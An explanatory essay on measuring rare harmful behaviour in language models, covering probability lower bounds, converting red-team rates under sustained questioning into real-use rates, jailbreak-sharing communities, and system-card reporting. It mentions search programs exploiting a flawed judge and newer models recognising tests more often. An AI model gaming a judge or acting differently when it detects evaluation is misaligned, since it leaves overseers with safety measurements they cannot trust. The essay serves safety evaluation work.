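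Search also exposes weaknesses in the judge. An early version of the self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and the search programs often exploited such gaps. The researchers had people review the transcripts and revised the criteria until the judge consistently agreed with the reviewers. Otherwise the investigator might have learned to elicit harmless responses that the judge marked as harmful, instead of finding real failures.

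### Why a lower bound can't certify safety

A lower bound can prove that a model fails a safety requirement. If a developer requires an elicitation probability below 1 in 100,000 for every prompt, and a reliable bound for one prompt is 1 in 10,000, the model has failed. But a bound of 1 in a billion doesn't show that the model has passed, because the true probability could still be 10% if the proposal model found only unusual versions of the bad reply.

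Training the investigator further might raise the lower bound from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10,000 with no change in the model, so comparing two models' lower bounds doesn't show which is safer. Certification requires an upper bound. A direct sample with no failures can provide one by the rule of three, but an upper bound of 1 in a billion would take about 3 billion independent draws.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a lower bound on the elicitation probability that avoids sampling error. For a fixed prompt, all possible replies form a tree that branches at every token. A program searches part of this tree for harmful replies and adds up their exact probabilities under the original model. Suppose, for illustration, that it finds three different replies with probabilities of 0.00002, 0.00001 and 0.000005. If the judge classified them correctly, the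 elicitation probability is at least 0.000035, however the program found them.

Such a bound can be far too low when the model can express the same harmful answer in many ways. A particular 100-token reply whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a total probability below 1 in 10^30, so the program might have to add up an enormous number of variants to get close to the true value.

### Access, rarity and type of claim

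| Method | Access needed | Rarity reached | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs | Gradients and exact input probabilities | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, for single tokens in small models | Estimate, but often zero for the rarest events |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Internal activations | Same as above | Estimate that assumes independence |
| Staged sampling of activations | Internal activations | Same as above | Estimate that depends on a fitted distribution |
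| Subset simulation with RareTrap | Replies only | About 1 in 4,000 | Estimate for artificial prompts |
| Propensity bound | Reply probabilities under both models | Depends on the search | Lower bound for the investigator's prompts |
| Adding up harmful replies | Exact reply probabilities | Depends on the search | Lower bound for one prompt |

Outside researchers can use RareTrap on a closed model, although generating thousands of long replies can be expensive. Computing the propensity bound requires the probability that the original model assigns to text it didn't write, which companies may not provide. The methods that have reached the rarest events require the most access, and researchers have tested them only on very small models.

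All these experiments use single prompts. Over many rounds of questioning, the ratios in a propensity bound would multiply across replies, as importance weights do, so the bound could become tiny even if the behaviour were common. A tester could reduce this shrinkage by letting the original model write most of the replies and using the proposal model only for the one or two that determine whether the behaviour appears.

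## From a rate under probing to a rate in use

To convert a rate under probing into a rate in use, a developer has to know how often real users press the model and whether they do it the same way as the test.

### The conversion formula

The developer sorts all conversations into kinds, so that each conversation belongs to exactly one. If kind k makes up a share sₖ of traffic, and the behaviour appears in a share rₖ of its conversations, then

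rate in use = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + s_K r_K.

With just two kinds, sustained questioning and everything else, this becomes

rate in use = s × r + (1 − s) × r₀.

Here s is the share of conversations with sustained questioning, r is the rate of the behaviour among them, and r₀ is its rate in all other conversations. The invented chatbot from earlier had an s of 0.2%, an r of 3% and an r₀ of zero, which gives an overall rate of 6 per 100,000. Even a small r₀ matters because it applies to nearly all the traffic. An r₀ of 6 per 100,000 would double the overall rate.

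The formula is correct if its inputs are right, but r is hard to measure. It is the rate of the behaviour when real users press the model, so a test measures it only if the test conversations resemble theirs.

### Defining the kinds

Developers should define each kind of conversation by what users write, not by whether they succeed. If a developer defined a kind as "conversations in which the user gets a forbidden answer", r would be 100% by definition, and s would be the rate that the developer wanted to calculate.

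Automatic definitions can also misclassify conversations. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) sorts conversations by toxicity scores. It counts a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's text score as toxic, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's does. This rule excludes polite requests for forbidden answers and may count an angry complaint about a late train as an attempt.

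When rates under sustained questioning differ by subject, it helps to measure each subject separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Claude Opus 5 in multi-turn tests about biological weapons, but worse in those about tracking and surveillance or influence operations. Whether harmful replies become more common overall depends on how many users pursue each subject.

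Conversation length matters too. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a first failure is 0.5% at every turn, and that 90% of real conversations with sustained questioning last five turns while the rest last 30. The behaviour then appears in 2.5% of the short conversations and 14% of the long ones, or 3.6% overall. A test that used only 30-turn conversations would overstate r by a factor of about four.

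### How common sustained questioning is

A developer can estimate s, the share of conversations that contain sustained questioning, by having people read a random sample. This takes far fewer conversations than counting the behaviour itself, because users try to elicit the behaviour much more often than they succeed. If 20 of 10,000 conversations contain sustained questioning, the estimate is 0.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.12% to 0.31%.

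Public datasets provide figures for related quantities. *WildChat* (2024), which introduced a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, ran two toxicity classifiers on users' messages. One flagged 8.12% of the messages, the other flagged 6.05%, and both flagged 3.73%. At least one classifier flagged about 10.4%, and the two agreed on about a third of those flagged messages. These figures are shares of messages, and a toxic message isn't necessarily part of an attempt to make the model misbehave.

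WildChat's users may also differ from those of a commercial product. According to *JailbreakHunter* (2024), jailbreak attempts are typically more common on public platforms that offer anonymity than on ChatGPT itself.

Even collections from people who set out to test models contain many ordinary conversations. *Mass-Scale Analysis* draws on red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker conference and on ShareGPT, a site that encouraged users to post their wildest chats. The researchers read a sample from these sources, and most of the conversations weren't jailbreak attempts. Users were asking general-knowledge questions or trying out the system, probably in preparation for an attempt. Counting every conversation from such a source as adversarial would greatly overstate the adversarial share.

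Figures on conversation length, such as those for WildChat and Bing, give only an upper limit on the share of conversations with sustained questioning, because most long conversations are probably harmless. Developers would have to measure the actual share in their own traffic.

### A worked example with ranges

Suppose a developer believes that between 0.05% and 0.5% of conversations contain sustained questioning, and that the behaviour appears in 1% to 5% of them (invented figures). If it never appears elsewhere, the lowest possible rate in use is

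0.0005 × 0.01 = 0.5 per 100,000,

and the highest is

0.005 × 0.05 = 25 per 100,000.

The upper limit is 50 times the lower one because the share is uncertain by a factor of 10 and the rate under probing by a factor of 5. The table shows how much two possible measurements would narrow this range. In one, people read 10,000 random conversations and find 20 with sustained questioning. In the other, testers hold 1,000 conversations and the behaviour appears in 30.

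| Measurement | Share of traffic | Rate under probing | Rate in use per 100,000 | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05%–0.5% | 1%–5% | 0.5–25 | 50 |
| Reading conversations | 0.12%–0.31% | 1%–5% | 1.2–15 | 13 |
| More tests | 0.05%–0.5% | 2.0%–4.3% | 1.0–21 | 21 |
| Both | 0.12%–0.31% | 2.0%–4.3% | 2.4–13 | 5 |

Reading conversations narrows the range most, because the share was the less certain of the two inputs. The advantage may be larger than the table suggests, since more test conversations reduce only the sampling error in the rate under probing. If the developer is mainly unsure whether users press the way the test does, running another 1,000 conversations with the same questioning program won't answer that.

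Multiplying the extremes gives a cautious range, because both inputs are unlikely to be at their limits together. If the two input ranges are 95% intervals, symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and their errors are independent, the 95% interval for the product is about 0.9 to 14 per 100,000. But the errors may be linked. A loose definition of sustained questioning raises the share and lowers the rate within it, so those errors partly cancel, while a trick that spreads online can raise both the share and the rate.

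The example also assumes that r₀ is zero. If the developer judged 200,000 other conversations and found no instances, the rule of three would still give r₀ an upper limit of 1.5 per 100,000. Adding that to the example's range barely changes its upper limit of 25, but raises its lower end from 0.5 to 2.

### Whether users press as the test does

For a model already in use, a developer can directly compare the behaviour's rate under probing with its rate among real users. A filter picks out conversations with sustained questioning, and a judge examines a random sample of them for the behaviour. If 0.2% of conversations involve sustained questioning, half a million conversations would contain about 1,000 of them.

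That comparison can also help forecast the next model's rate in real use. Suppose the behaviour appears in 4% of the old model's test conversations but only 2% of its real conversations with sustained questioning. If it appears in 6% of the new model's test conversations, the forecast for real conversations of that kind is 3%. This assumes that the ratio of one half stays the same, and there are several reasons why it might not.

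Users learn from one another. *Do Anything Now* (2023) studied 7,308 accounts that posted prompts on sites such as Discord and found that 803 of them had shared jailbreaks. Most of the 803 did so only once, but 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, with an average of nine prompts each. One account refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days. These accounts belonged to communities that trade prompts, so 803 in 7,308 isn't the share of chatbot users who attempt jailbreaks. The study does show that an ordinary user can copy a method that took someone else months to develop. If a shared trick doubled s from 0.2% to 0.4% and raised r from 3% to 10%, the rate in use would rise from 6 to 40 per 100,000.

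The model also affects how users behave. A user who gets a forbidden answer at once has no need to keep asking, so a more compliant model could lead to less sustained questioning and more of the behaviour. In that case, s would fall while r₀ rose. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* adds that new tools, world events and seasonal habits can change the mix of conversations after a release.

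The ratio also changes if the new model recognises tests more often than the old one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test recognition than GPT-6 Astra. After GPT-6.2's resistance to jailbreaks declined, OpenAI also adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses, so a rate measured before that change wouldn't apply to the released version.

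### Adversarial prompts compared with replayed traffic

OpenAI's deployment simulation study tested a conversion of this kind against real rates. Besides replaying ordinary conversations, the researchers made forecasts from Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. These forecasts cover nine categories of disallowed content across three releases, or 27 cases in all. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

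The researchers predicted the direction of change by comparing the old and new models' scores on the Challenging Prompts. These predictions were right in 7 of the 13 cases, about what guessing would achieve, while predictions from replayed traffic were right in 12. Three of the six misses on the Challenging Prompts were in extremist content, where every model scored 0% unsafe. Those scores gave no direction, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. Without that category, the Challenging Prompts gave the right direction in 7 of 10 cases and replayed traffic in 9 of 10, a much smaller gap.

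The researchers also converted GPT-5.4's scores into forecast rates. For each category they fitted a line,

log(real rate) = α × log(unsafe share in the test) + β,

to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and read off the rate for GPT-5.4. The table shows five of the nine categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 | Converted from Challenging Prompts | Replayed traffic | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 |
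|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 11.4 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 |
| Extremist content | 4.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Across all nine categories, the median error calculated from the published rates was a factor of about 1.9 for the converted forecasts and 1.5 for replayed traffic. Assuming no change since GPT-5.2 would have given a factor of 1.4. The conversion was therefore tolerable in most categories, but largely because the fitted lines already included past real rates, which hadn't changed much.

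Its two worst errors came in the categories where GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the test prompts. The forecast for extremist content, where the earlier models had also scored 0%, was roughly 46 times too low. For non-violent crime, the unsafe share fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero, and the forecast was about 16 times too low. None of the three earlier models had scored near zero in that category, so there was no data to guide the line's shape near zero.

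Replayed traffic was more accurate in six of the nine categories, and the statistical test also favoured it (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat the test result as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the converted forecasts after seeing the real rates. The Challenging Prompts are hard cases from past traffic rather than conversations between a tester and the new model, so the study provides no evidence on how well a rate under sustained questioning would convert to a rate in use.

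### Severe and very rare events

A test on hard prompts can correctly show that a new model fails less often on them, even when the model fails more often overall. In an invented example, hard prompts make up 0.1% of traffic. The new model cuts the failure rate on them from 10% to 5% but raises the rate on all other prompts from 5 to 15 per 100,000. The overall rate then rises from 15 to 20 per 100,000.

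For some behaviours, the hard cases are the ones that matter. Suppose one conversation in a million comes from someone who wants help with a mass-casualty weapon, and the model gives it in 10% of those conversations. The rate in use is then 1 in 10 million, which is too low for a replay to measure, but a billion conversations would still contain about 100 cases. Staging 1,000 conversations of this kind would produce about 100 failures, enough to tell whether a change to the model had cut the rate to 5%. The developer can act on that result without knowing exactly how many such users there are.

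The OpenAI comparison covers behaviours with real rates between about 4 and 110 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, a range in which replay works reasonably well. OpenAI recommends adversarial tests for rare but severe risks and describes deployment simulation as a supplement to them.

Adversarial tests can also support an upper bound. If none of 1,000 test conversations shows the behaviour, the rule of three puts r below 0.3%. If s is at most 0.5%, sustained questioning contributes at most

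0.005 × 0.003 = 1.5 per 100,000.

A developer would have to find no cases in 200,000 randomly drawn conversations to get the same bound from traffic. Using the test instead is valid only if the testers draw out the behaviour at least as effectively as real users do. One user with a method unknown to the testers can break that assumption. The bound also does not apply to conversations without sustained questioning.

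### What a report should state

Readers can judge or reuse a rate only if they know how the developer obtained it. The table lists seven details they need and applies them to the sections on model safety and jailbreaks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026.

| Item | What readers need | GPT-6 Astra card |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and judge | The criterion and the judge's error rates | General criteria, based on OpenAI's policies or on whether a reply could help with harm; no error rates for the judge |
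| Query distribution | Where the queries come from and how common they are in use | Difficult cases from real traffic, and attacks written by other models; no share of traffic |
| Denominator | Replies, conversations, users or attempts | Test cases and attacks; no rate for real traffic |
| Budget | Turns per conversation and attempts per goal | Multi-turn results for different numbers of attempts; no turn limit in the description |
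| Interval or bound | The range, and which errors it includes | 95% intervals for the fixed set of jailbreaks |
| Assumptions | What must hold for the rate to apply elsewhere | A warning that error rates don't represent average traffic, and that the tests leave out the product's other safeguards |
| Forecast | A rate that the developer can check after release | None in these sections |

The most important omission is the share of traffic, because nobody can convert these results into a rate in use without it. Readers also need to know how many attacks the product's other safeguards stop. If those safeguards blocked, for example, 90% of the attacks that succeed against the model alone, they would cut r to a tenth of its value.

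The multi-turn results are close to what a conversion requires. For a budget of n attempts, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands all n, and it reports how the model's success rate changes with n. A developer could weight these results by how many attempts real users make. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker has a 1% chance of success with one attempt and a 10% chance with 20. If 90% of determined users stop after one attempt and the rest make 20, then 1.9% of all determined users succeed.

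Comparisons with older models need more care because attacker models wrote the fixed jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can therefore be expected to score lower. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training. This tests whether Astra's resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

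Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI does use deployment simulation. In more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks based on its employees' work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tasks can't be used to estimate the missing rates for public conversations.

For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed in advance its judges, its scoring rule and the checking period, which ran from 7 to 21 days after release. A forecast for a behaviour under sustained questioning could be set up the same way. With the figures from the worked example, it might read: "Between 7 and 21 days after release, we expect this judge to find the behaviour in 2.4 to 13 of every 100,000 conversations. We assume that 0.12% to 0.31% of conversations contain sustained questioning, that users press the model the way our test does, for up to 10 turns, and that the behaviour doesn't appear in other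 conversations."
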